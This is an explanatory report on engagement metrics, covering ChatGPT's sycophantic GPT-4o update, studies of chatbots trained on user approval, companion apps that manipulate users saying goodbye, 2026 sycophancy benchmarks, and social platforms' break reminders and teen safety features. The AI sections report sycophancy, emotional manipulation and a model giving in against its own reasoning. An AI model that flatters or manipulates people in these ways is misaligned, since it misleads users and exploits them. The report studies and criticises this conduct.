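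The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably made the shift larger. It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up signal.

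The update generally looked good on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who chat with a model before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec discouraged it, but no test in the launch process measured it.

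The company therefore had to decide whether to act on the good numbers or on the unease of a few experienced people. It launched because users had responded well, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". Facebook's managers had also been reluctant to accept changes that lowered MSI, the engagement score they used as a stand-in for well-being.

OpenAI responded much faster than Facebook had. By Sunday it could see a problem with the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, whereas Facebook took more than a year to stop rewarding angry reactions after its data scientists had linked them to misinformation. But OpenAI had an earlier model ready to restore, and the flattery was so obvious that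 it was hard to miss, so a milder change in the same direction might have stayed in place.

In a first post that week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. The second post, on 2 May, made more specific promises:

- OpenAI would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".
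- It would add tests of sycophancy to the launch process and give more weight to hands-on testers.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first of these promises is the most valuable because it covers what OpenAI will do when a popular model behaves badly. It is also hard to check, since outsiders can read the announcements but rarely hear about cancelled launches.

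### What happened when other companies trained on approval

Meta has published the kind of numbers OpenAI left out. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They tested the versions on Meta AI users, with at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the smaller weight, while hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness scores fell by 16% with the larger one.

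The 28% increase in hearts was small in absolute terms, from about 0.10% of messages to 0.128%. But training for these rare reactions also changed ordinary replies. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also learned to say goodbye more often, because goodbyes attract hearts. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who weren't leaving.

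Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Training for approval can therefore make conversations end sooner. A company could stop counting time spent, as OpenAI says it has, and still train its chatbot to please users.

Nie and colleagues later encountered the same problem with Meta's characters as had occurred with ChatGPT. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups scored flattery highly. Meta decided to use such predictions only to help select training examples, not as a direct target for reinforcement learning. That is a sensible precaution, though Meta took it to protect a product whose stated goal was engagement.

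In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for problems more serious than cheerfulness and flattery. They used automated analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations to find cases where a chat could distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. The most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations with user ratings, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe signs of these problems.

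The researchers also checked whether a reward model would correct this. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to pick the best. The chosen replies were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest. The reward model didn't reliably screen out the harmful replies, though it didn't strongly favour them either, as raw ratings might have suggested it would.

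Another of their results bears on OpenAI's promise to focus on long-term satisfaction. People who sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it gave lower ratings than average. People who appeared to have adopted a false belief gave higher ratings than average, and most of them still held the belief. Asking for ratings later should therefore reveal more of the advice that people come to regret, but it may do little to reveal false beliefs, because people who hold them can remain satisfied.

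### Who comes back, and why

Some developers were training chatbots to prolong use well before ChatGPT. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how Microsoft optimised XiaoIce for the expected number of turns in a conversation. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chai Research, a companion app maker, used a reward model built from users' behaviour to discard less engaging replies. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%.

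Meta measured use of its characters in two ways. "Breadth" was the average share of periods in a test during which a person used the product, so it measured return visits. "Depth" was total use among people who used the product at all. Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new models improved on their predecessors, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. People use these characters for entertainment and company, so a more engaging character may simply be a better product. But the main measures Nie and colleagues list for the characters' replies, such as length, emojis and preachiness, don't cover dependence or how people felt afterwards.

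OpenAI's measure of daily, weekly or monthly return visits does not distinguish an accountant with a new tax question every morning from someone who can't start the day without asking ChatGPT what to do first. Sharma and colleagues describe Claude users who resemble the second person. These users asked questions such as "should I shower or eat first", worried about reaching their message limits, and kept coming back after saying they meant to act on their own. The researchers studied 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe signs of reliance, from a sample of 1.5 million. They looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow the same people from day to day.

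People like this may be few, but they carry more weight in a daily count. For example, if 95 people use a chatbot once a week and five use it every day, the count on an average day includes about 14 of the weekly users (95 ÷ 7) and all five daily users. The daily users make up about 27% of that count, but only 5% of a monthly count, which includes each person once. OpenAI named daily, weekly and monthly use in its August 2025 post without saying which matters most, and the choice affects how much the company gains from habitual use.

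Return visits can also influence training without being a direct target. Retention is hard to build into a reward model because it depends on much more than a single reply. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on a person's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. If 40% of people would otherwise have stayed, that means about 42%. This is only a correlation, and people who already liked the chatbot may have given more hearts. But a company that chooses a training signal because it correlates with retention is indirectly training for return visits.

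### When users try to leave

The clearest experiments on prolonging use concern how chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, tested six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative, such as by making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye.

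| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and unlike the others, it sold no premium extras at the time. Its result shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave, although one app can't show whether its purpose or its business model made the difference. The audit also can't show whether the other companies wanted these replies or their models had learned them in training.

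To test whether the replies keep people chatting, the researchers built a companion chatbot and asked 1,161 adults to talk with it for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. On average, people who received a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed another 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Replies that used guilt, pressure or a pretend grab of the arm also kept people longer than the polite farewell did.

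Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while anger led people to write more in response to all the manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among a sample of those who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, and one reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough". In a second experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect did not depend on a long relationship.

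De Freitas and colleagues then showed the replies to another group and asked whether they would stop using such an app. On a 100-point scale, the intention to quit was 74 for the grab and 46 for a neutral farewell. It was 43 for the curiosity hook, even though people recognised the hook as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. The hook would therefore do better in an A/B test that counted messages, and the company might not learn of the problem from complaints or cancellations.

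These experiments measured extra minutes in a single conversation with a chatbot that people had been paid to try. They don't show that anyone came back the next day, and they tested companion apps rather than general assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude.

### How sycophantic models are in 2026

Sycophancy is easier to test than dependence because a researcher can find it in a single conversation. The older tests have become too easy. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed little or no sycophancy on the kind of probe researchers introduced in 2023. But Haiku accepted users' one-sided framing of a conflict in half the cases on a newer test, though the sample was only ten prompts.

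Longer conversations reveal more than short ones. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays a confident, mistaken and persistent user who invents a new argument at every turn. The target model "collapses" when it states the user's false belief as true in its own voice. One set of 100 questions rested on false facts and another on stereotypes. The table shows the share of questions on which each model collapsed.

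| Model | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The false-fact figures include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its own score, though a human checker agreed with its verdicts 88% of the time. Few people argue with a chatbot about traffic lights for 25 turns, so the figures measure how a model behaves under unusual pressure, not how often users encounter sycophancy.

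When models gave in and the researchers could read their reasoning, it still contained the correct answer in 50% to 89% of the cases analysed. In one case, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. More knowledge would not fix such a failure. Emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with giving in, which is worrying for chatbots that people turn to when they are upset.

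Newer models are not always less sycophantic than older ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited Google's models with prompts that fish for praise, counting scores above 4 as severe. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 2.77, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.15 and Gemini 3.0 Pro 3.29.

Most researchers test models through the interface that developers use, but the models may behave differently in the apps that the public uses. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared the two for ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The apps were generally more likely than the developer interface to validate people whom the forum had blamed, soften criticism of them or accept their version of events. In the most extreme case, the odds were 7.6 times as high,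 which would raise a rate of 20% to about 65%.

DeepSeek's results were a large exception. When the researchers presented the same conflict from each side in turn, DeepSeek told both people they were not at fault in 82% of cases through the developer interface, but in only 43% through its app. Klem and Peters also cite an earlier comparison by Kirgis and colleagues, who rated overt praise and sycophancy in long conversations on a scale up to 3. GPT-4o averaged 1.66 in ChatGPT and GPT-5 averaged 0.78. OpenAI's later model was considerably less flattering on that test, though subtler flattery may remain.

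### What developers publish about their own measures

These benchmarks let outsiders compare models, but they don't show what a company rewards. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was improving how it measures "real-world usefulness over the long term", beyond whether someone liked an answer in the moment. That is the right thing to measure after the GPT-4o episode, but the post gave no definition, score or target. Anthropic's researchers have published an unflattering analysis of their own users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues recommend building people's long-term outcomes into reward models, but this is a training proposal and doesn't state how Anthropic judges Claude's success. Meta has given the fullest account of the three, with formulas, test lengths and results for each release of its characters, and its formulas measure engagement.

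## Break reminders and time limits

A company can offer people tools for limiting their own use while still measuring its success by engagement. The most common tool is a message that appears after a set time and suggests stopping. Its effect depends largely on whether people have to switch it on and how easily they can dismiss it.

### TikTok's 60-minute limit

*New features for teens and families on TikTok* (Keenan, 2023) announced that every account belonging to someone under 18 would get a 60-minute daily limit by default. After the hour was up, teenagers would have to enter a passcode to keep watching, which Keenan, TikTok's head of trust and safety, described as making "an active decision to extend that time". They could also opt out of the limit, but if they then spent more than 100 minutes on TikTok in a day, the app would prompt them to set their own.

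*TikTok is installing a 1-hour time limit for children and teens* (Chapman, 2023) reported that the rule was stricter for children under 13, who needed a parent to set or enter the passcode and then got only 30 more minutes. Requiring a parent was the main difference between a real limit and a reminder.

Keenan wrote that an earlier prompt had increased use of TikTok's screen-time tools by 234%. That means use more than tripled, but he gave no starting figure. If 1% of teenagers had used the tools before, about 3% would have used them afterwards.

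TikTok also had a more useful number, which it did not publish. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reported that teenagers spent about 108.5 minutes a day on the app before the company tested the 60-minute limit and about 107 minutes with it, a fall of 1.5 minutes, or 1.4%. If nobody had been able to get past the limit, the average would have fallen by at least 48.5 minutes, so the actual fall was only about 3% of that.

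Most of the viewing beyond the first hour continued. The average could still include a larger effect on a few people, since some teenagers may have stopped at an hour while nearly everyone else typed in the code to keep watching.

TikTok measured the time limit's success by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", according to the internal documents that Allyn and colleagues read. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Another employee said the goal was to "contribute to DAU [daily active users] and retention". By those measures, a limit that barely changed viewing could still succeed. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that TikTok did not revisit the issue after the test.

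### How the test result became public

These passages come from a lawsuit that Kentucky filed in October 2024, after 14 attorneys general had investigated TikTok for more than two years. The states had signed confidentiality agreements with the company, so they blacked out its internal material in their complaints. But reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could read the blacked-out text in Kentucky's complaint by copying it and pasting it elsewhere, which exposed about 30 pages. A judge sealed the whole complaint at the attorney general's request, but the station had already published excerpts.

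TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He also said NPR, the US public radio network, was highly irresponsible to publish sealed material. In the same statement, he said TikTok had voluntarily launched safety features, including default screen-time limits.

The objection has some force, because Kentucky's lawyers chose the quotations and the material is mostly their summaries of longer documents. Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a court brief for school districts suing TikTok and other platforms, gave more context a year later, but it doesn't help TikTok much. According to the brief, the line about not reducing time comes from a product document that gave daily active users and retention as the aim.

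The districts' lawyers also allege that TikTok's safety team proposed a "hard cap" on teenagers' use in late 2022. The government relations team, which was facing criticism from US and European politicians, instead wanted a limit that teenagers could turn off, and TikTok launched one. Managers had already decided how much viewing time they were willing to lose to any screen-time tool, though the figure is redacted. The lawyers selected these passages too, and the claims remain allegations. But TikTok could answer the complaint that the evidence is old by publishing a newer test.

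TikTok also shows videos that encourage people to stop scrolling, but viewers can swipe past them like any other video. An executive called them "useful in a good talking point" with policymakers but "not altogether effective", according to Allyn and colleagues.

### Instagram's "Take a Break"

TikTok at least switched its limit on for every teenager, whereas Instagram's equivalent, "Take a Break", began as a setting that people had to find and turn on. They could choose a full-screen alert after 10, 20 or 30 minutes, according to Digital Trends' *Instagram’s Take a Break feature will nudge teens to spend less time*. Fortune (2021) reproduced a sample message that suggested closing the app and taking a few deep breaths, or writing down what was on your mind.

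Instagram launched its break reminders on 7 December 2021, the day before its head, Adam Mosseri, testified to Congress about social media's effects on young people. Mosseri (2021) wrote in the announcement, *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online*, that in early tests more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on.

He did not say how many had set them. In August 2026, at a trial in Oakland, California, lawyers for four US states produced an internal document showing that at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used the feature. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that Mosseri agreed that Meta had never disclosed this figure and that parents could not have known it. He said the reminders had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped".

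George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team, gave the jury even lower figures. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volichenko's team found fewer than 0.165% of teenagers had switched the tool on and then taken the break. These figures come from different counts, but roughly, out of 1,000 teenagers, about 18 would turn the reminders on, 16 of those would leave them on (Mosseri's 90%), and one or two would take a break.

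Volichenko's team had argued for turning the feature on automatically for younger teenagers. He testified that managers refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". These metrics measure how long and how often people use Meta's products. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Volichenko left the company soon afterwards. According to Stanciuc, he also described a widespread fear inside Instagram that safety features turned on by default would cause large declines, which several levels of management would then have to explain to their superiors.

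Mosseri gave the court a simpler explanation, saying "Most teens didn't want it," according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). He may be partly right, but we can't tell from low uptake whether people didn't want the feature or never found it. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, acknowledged that the company knew fewer people would use it if it wasn't the default. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, called it "designed to fail", according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*.

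Instagram made the reminder the default for teenagers in September 2024, nearly three years after launching it and about a year after the states sued. Mosseri said this made the early figures "entirely moot" and that usage had since improved a great deal. But high usage is nearly automatic when the reminder is on by default. It would now be more useful to know how many teenagers close the app when the reminder appears.

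### YouTube's billions of reminders

YouTube introduced a break reminder in 2018, also as an optional setting. The reminder pauses the video until the viewer dismisses it or presses play, according to Google's help page *Take a break reminder*. YouTube added a bedtime reminder in 2020. The school districts' lawyers say YouTube turned both on by default for 13- to 17-year-olds in 2021, three years before Instagram did the same. YouTube has since made both reminders fill the screen. Teenagers now see the break reminder every 60 minutes unless they change the setting, and the default bedtime runs from 10pm to 6am.

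YouTube was therefore quicker than Meta to use defaults, but its published figures are of little use for judging the results because they include reminders that viewers ignored. Think with Google, the company's marketing site, reported that YouTube had delivered more than a billion break reminders within about a year. By 2020 the total had passed three billion, according to Fast Company Middle East's *YouTube is doubling down on ‘bedtime’ reminders. Do they work?*

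When lawyers for the school districts asked whether people acted on the reminders, a YouTube witness answered, "We don't track that." The company did track how its well-being tools affected its business metrics. The lawyers quote an internal document in which such features were "expected to be neutral", and they say that a neutral effect on watch time was one of the criteria for success. If a reminder to stop watching works, and millions of teenagers see it by default, it should lower their watch time. The expectation could be innocent for a tool that few people switch on, because the tool could help those few and still hardly change the total for a site with over a billion users.

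The districts' lawyers also criticise the reminders' design, saying that at launch the break reminder highlighted the button for dismissing it, and the bedtime reminder offered "dismiss" and "snooze" but no button for leaving YouTube. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, told Fast Company that such reminders would work for a small proportion of people, because nothing happens to anyone who ignores them.

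YouTube product managers for young users wrote that "we fall behind most popular Social Media Platforms in app level time limits". The quote appears in *YouTube Addiction Inc* (2026), a collection of court exhibits from the campaign group Tech Oversight Project.

### Harder limits

These tools all let the person who is already watching decide whether to stop. Stricter versions lock the app or let only a parent extend the time.

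| Tool | When it acts | How to carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram's "Take a Break" (at launch) | After 10, 20 or 30 minutes, if switched on | Dismiss the alert |
| YouTube's break reminder for teenagers | Every 60 minutes by default | Dismiss it or press play |
| TikTok's limit for ages 13 to 17 | After 60 minutes in a day | Enter a passcode |
| TikTok's limit for under-13s | After 60 minutes in a day | A parent enters a passcode for 30 more minutes |
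| Douyin's youth mode for under-14s | After 40 minutes in a day, and from 10pm to 6am | Not possible |

Douyin is the Chinese version of TikTok, and ByteDance developed both. According to the districts' lawyers, Douyin introduced its youth mode in 2021 for users it had verified as under 14. It also gave minors an unskippable five-second pause between videos. An internal document contrasted "Douyin's focus on addiction" with TikTok's focus on "agency", meaning people's control over their own choices.

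ByteDance knew how to build a hard limit. The lawyers say Douyin's controls greatly reduced excessive use, but they give no figure. The comparison with TikTok is also imperfect, because Douyin's strictest rules cover children under 14 whose ages it has checked, and so don't restrict a 12-year-old using an adult's account.

The case for letting teenagers decide has some merit. Keenan pointed out that researchers haven't agreed on how much screen time is too much, and a 17-year-old may have good reasons to watch for longer than an hour. But according to the districts' lawyers, half of the teenagers in TikTok's focus groups said they wanted a limit they couldn't ignore, such as one that shut off the app. An optional lock would have served those teenagers without restricting anyone else.

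Independent experiments suggest that even people who have agreed to cut down on social media find it very hard. In September 2026, ConsumerAffairs described an attempt to repeat a 2018 study, which had found that limiting social media reduced loneliness, and reduced depressive symptoms in people who began with high levels of depression. In three new studies, researchers randomly assigned 644 iPhone users under 30 either to carry on as usual or to limit their use for three weeks, in most cases to 30 minutes a day. People with limits reported no greater improvement in well-being than those without.

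Few people kept to the limits, however. The participants had been using social media for nearly three hours a day. Among the 346 people with a time limit whom the researchers could follow up, only one in ten had even one week below 30 minutes a day. In a fourth study, the researchers gave 229 people a 60-minute limit and daily reminders. More than half didn't meet the target on any of the 21 days, and only two people met it every day.

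That fourth study tested something fairly close to TikTok's limit, except that the people running it wanted the intervention to work. It suggests that a sincere reminder might have done little better than TikTok's, so the small fall in TikTok's test doesn't by itself prove bad faith. It also makes the limit a weak basis for claims about protecting teenagers.

The studies can't show whether a hard stop would make people happier, because so few participants cut down as far as they were asked to. They tested willpower and reminders on young adults who could still open the apps. A lock would surely reduce the time people spend on the locked app, but it's unclear whether they would use that time to sleep, see friends or open a different app.

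Companies have recently moved towards limits that parents control. Since January 2026, parents have been able to limit a child's daily time on YouTube Shorts to as little as zero, according to The Star's *Take a break* (2026). Ruwitch's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that Meta accepted a default two-hour limit that only a parent can lift, as part of a settlement with US states.

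### ChatGPT's reminder

ChatGPT's reminder, which OpenAI introduced in August 2025, is at the gentle end of this range. The pop-up reads "Just checking in", followed by a message that the user has been chatting for a while and the question "is this a good time for a break?" The two buttons in OpenAI's published image are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

Neither button clearly ends the conversation. As with YouTube's early reminders, leaving takes a separate action, while continuing has its own button. "This was helpful" is also an odd choice if OpenAI wants to learn whether people take breaks, because someone can press it out of politeness and keep typing. Clicks would show that people liked the reminder, but not whether it changed what they did.

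OpenAI said the reminders would appear "during long sessions" but did not specify how long a session had to be. It promised to keep adjusting them so that they "feel natural and helpful", a goal that concerns users' impressions of the reminders rather than how many people stop. In a later post, OpenAI said it had rolled out the reminders to all users, which avoids the low uptake that Instagram had. It listed them again in a post on sensitive conversations, alongside crisis hotlines and changes to its models. These announcements show that the feature exists but include no figure for how many people took a break.

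The reminder also does little to hurt OpenAI's results on its own stated measures, which include return visits but not time spent. Someone who takes a break after two hours and comes back in the morning counts as a success. TikTok's employees had hoped their screen-time tools would help retention in the same way.

A chatbot maker has options that a video platform lacks, because it can shape the chatbot's side of the conversation. A pop-up suggesting a break will do little if the next reply ends with a tempting offer to continue, like the "one more thing" that kept people chatting in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. A developer that wanted shorter sessions could train the model to let a finished conversation end, without any pop-up.

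Chatbot makers can also build limits that users can't dismiss, as Claude's message limits show. Those limits ration an expensive service and have nothing to do with well-being, but they show that the technology is simple. Character.AI went further when it announced an end to open-ended chat for under-18s, which no passcode can restore.

### What would show that a reminder works

A company could find out whether a reminder works with the same A/B tests it uses for other features. Suppose a chatbot maker takes 20,000 people who have been chatting for an hour and shows the reminder to a random half. Within five minutes, 3,000 of the people who saw the reminder leave, as do 2,700 of those who didn't. The reminder therefore led about 300 people to leave, or 3% of those who saw it. If 200 of them return within the hour, the effect on their total use that day is even smaller.

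These numbers are invented, but they show why neither reminders sent nor sessions ended would be enough. To support a claim that its reminder helps people control their time, a company would have to publish:

- when the reminder appears, how many people see it, and what share of them it reaches again after they ignore it;
- the difference in total daily use between people who get the reminder and a random group who don't, over several weeks, since people may learn to click it away;
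- separate results for minors and for the heaviest users, whom an average can hide;
- whether people with the reminder sleep better, regret less of their time or feel more in control, because fewer minutes are only a rough guide to well-being.

Little of this would require new methods. TikTok had before-and-after figures for its limit, and YouTube checked its well-being tools against its business measures. It would be harder to decide before the test how large a fall in use would count as success, and to promise to keep a reminder that reaches that target even if fewer people come back the next day.

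## Safety features for teenagers

Break reminders leave the decision to the teenager. Companies have also promised features that protect minors whatever they decide, such as stopping strangers from messaging them or hiding posts about self-harm. For a feature like this to work, a company has to do several things:

- know which users are minors;
- switch the feature on for them, because few people change their settings;
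- build it so that nobody can easily get round it, on purpose or by accident;
- keep it working for years after the announcement.

Modest failures at each stage compound. Suppose a company recognises 80% of its teenage users, 90% of those have the feature switched on, and the feature stops 70% of the messages it should stop for them. Even if the feature is kept in working order, it stops only about half of the messages it should across all teenage users (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504). The real share would probably be lower, because teenagers who lie about their age or turn protections off may also encounter the most messages that should be stopped.

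### Hidden likes

In November 2019, Facebook and Instagram introduced a prototype called Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on a post from everyone except the person who posted it. According to Harvard's Shorenstein Center, the aim was to ease teenagers' anxiety about how many likes they got, though internal documents suggest that the company also hoped to improve its reputation.

The trial lowered measures of revenue, advertising and engagement. The Shorenstein Center reports that likes became less important to teenagers and that their well-being improved. But in 2020 employees told Zuckerberg in a slide, "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures." Screenagers, a site about young people and screens, takes the quotation from *The Wall Street Journal*.

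Both accounts could be right, because a teenager can care less about likes without feeling happier overall. The company's feature therefore had a narrow benefit and a measurable cost.

Instagram introduced an option to hide likes in May 2021. According to *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, a 2025 report by the children's advocacy group Fairplay, a teenager had to publish a post, hide the likes in that post's settings, and then do the same for every later post. Instagram had also removed the option to hide view counts, without announcing the change.

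ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settlement sparks social media changes for teens* (2026) lists hidden likes among the changes that Meta agreed with US states in August 2026. Once a judge approves the deal, likes will be hidden by default for under-18s in participating states. The deal came nearly seven years after the trial of hidden likes began.

### From private accounts to Teen Accounts

Instagram made another protection the default much sooner. In July 2021 it began setting under-16s' accounts to private, so that only followers they had approved could see their posts. Teenagers who wanted more followers could still go public with a single switch, and Fairplay notes that the app didn't explain the risks.

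Instagram's Teen Accounts, launched in September 2024, closed most of that gap. They were private by default, applied the strictest settings for messages and sensitive content, reminded teenagers to leave the app after 60 minutes of use a day, and muted notifications from 10pm to 7am. Under-16s needed a parent's permission to loosen any of these settings, while 16- and 17-year-olds could generally change them alone.

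Meta announced Teen Accounts just before a House of Representatives hearing on the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill Meta had lobbied against. Fairplay thinks the timing was deliberate, and Meta had also released "Take a Break" just before a hearing. As announced, the default protections in Teen Accounts were much stronger than those Instagram had previously offered teenagers.

### Testing 47 features

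Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, tested Instagram's protections in March 2025, then repeated the tests in June and July with the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy. They started from Meta's list of 53 safety announcements and dropped six. Testing two of those would have meant uploading harmful material, and the other four weren't mainly about safety.

The testers set up accounts for invented teenagers, parents and adult strangers. They left the teenagers' settings at their defaults, tried the features straight after creating the accounts and again two weeks later, and recorded their screens. They graded each feature on a three-colour scale:

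- **Red:** the feature had gone, or someone could get round it in under three minutes, perhaps by accident.
- **Yellow:** it worked but had a serious limitation, such as reducing harm without preventing it or needing the user to switch it on.
- **Green:** it worked, prevented harm and reached users without their having to look for it.

| Type of feature | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
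| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent and compulsive use | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks, Teen Accounts and parental controls | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **47** | **30** | **9** | **8** |

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called some of the assessments "dangerously misleading". In an Associated Press story carried by First Amendment Watch, Meta objected that the testers had judged features by what they wanted rather than by what Meta had promised. The testers agreed that one feature, which lets users hide comments manually, worked as described, but they criticised it for putting the burden on the person receiving the comments.

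Meta's criticism of the ratings has some merit. Under the published criteria, a feature that did exactly what the company had said could get a yellow if teenagers had to turn it on. Hiding likes got a red although users could still do it one post at a time. The total of 47 features is also rough, since one of them was an announcement that Teen Accounts were coming to the European Union. But the testers weren't always strict, and they appear to have given a green to a dashboard that teenagers have to open themselves.

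The objection doesn't apply to the worst results. Nine of Meta's features never appeared during testing and seemed to have been dropped, including a nudge meant to appear after ten minutes of late-night use. The testers couldn't find "Take a Break" in the settings either, although they did find the newer 60-minute reminder, which teenagers could snooze for the day.

The report's publishers had a stake in the result, because they campaign for the Kids Online Safety Act and bereaved parents founded two of the groups. But Reuters' *Teens still at risk on Instagram despite safety features* (2025) reports that Laura Edelson of Northeastern University oversaw a review of the findings, and that Reuters confirmed some of them with its own tests.

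Fairplay says that tests like these can't measure how often teenagers come to harm. Stone told Reuters, without giving figures, that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. That could be true even if every red grade was fair, because a filter that a tester can get around in three minutes may still block a lot of content. Counting complaints wouldn't show how often teenagers come to harm either. Time described another report on Teen Accounts that autumn, in which 56% of teenage users said they hadn't reported harmful content or unwanted messages because they were "used to it now".

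### Which protections held

All eight features for sensitive content failed, often for simple reasons. Instagram blocked searches for phrases linked to self-harm, but when a tester made a typing error, it suggested accounts that promoted self-harm. Meta's AI, answering on the same screen, had correctly identified the topic of the search. Reuters got past a block on an eating-disorder term by leaving out a space. Instagram also blocked some terms in English but not in Spanish.

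Meta's safety staff described some of these weaknesses in internal documents that Reuters saw. They warned that the company had failed to maintain its systems for detecting eating-disorder and self-harm content, so it couldn't reliably keep its promise to avoid recommending such posts to teenagers. They also acknowledged that Meta was slow to update its block on search terms used by potential child predators. Stone said the company had since dealt with the search problem by combining a new automated system with human input.

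These warnings are stronger evidence than the test accounts because they came from people responsible for the systems. Staff raised the problems while Meta was promoting its teen-safety features to parents.

The rules on contact from strangers eventually worked better. In March 2021 Instagram said adults could no longer start private chats with teenagers who didn't follow them. Four years later, Béjar found that an adult still could by replying to a teenager's Story, a post that disappears after a day. Meta then fixed the fault, and in the summer tests adults could not message teenagers who didn't follow them. But Meta left the existing conversations in place and didn't warn the teenagers involved.

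Instagram now stops adults from messaging teenagers who don't follow them, as Meta promised in 2021. However, it still recommended adult strangers for teenagers to follow, and a teenager who followed one could then receive messages from that adult. Teenagers could also send the first message to adults who didn't follow them. The features that block strangers from tagging teenagers, mute notifications at night and require parents to approve looser settings also worked.

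Most of the features that worked enforce a simple rule about who can do what, or when, while many of those that failed relied on interpreting posts, searches or messages. This precedent is unpromising for chatbots, because their makers can't protect a teenager from a harmful reply without interpreting the conversation.

### Finding the teenagers

These defaults all depend on knowing a user's age. Instagram has relied heavily on the date of birth people give when they sign up, so a ten-year-old who claims to be 13 will count as an adult at 15 and lose the protections.

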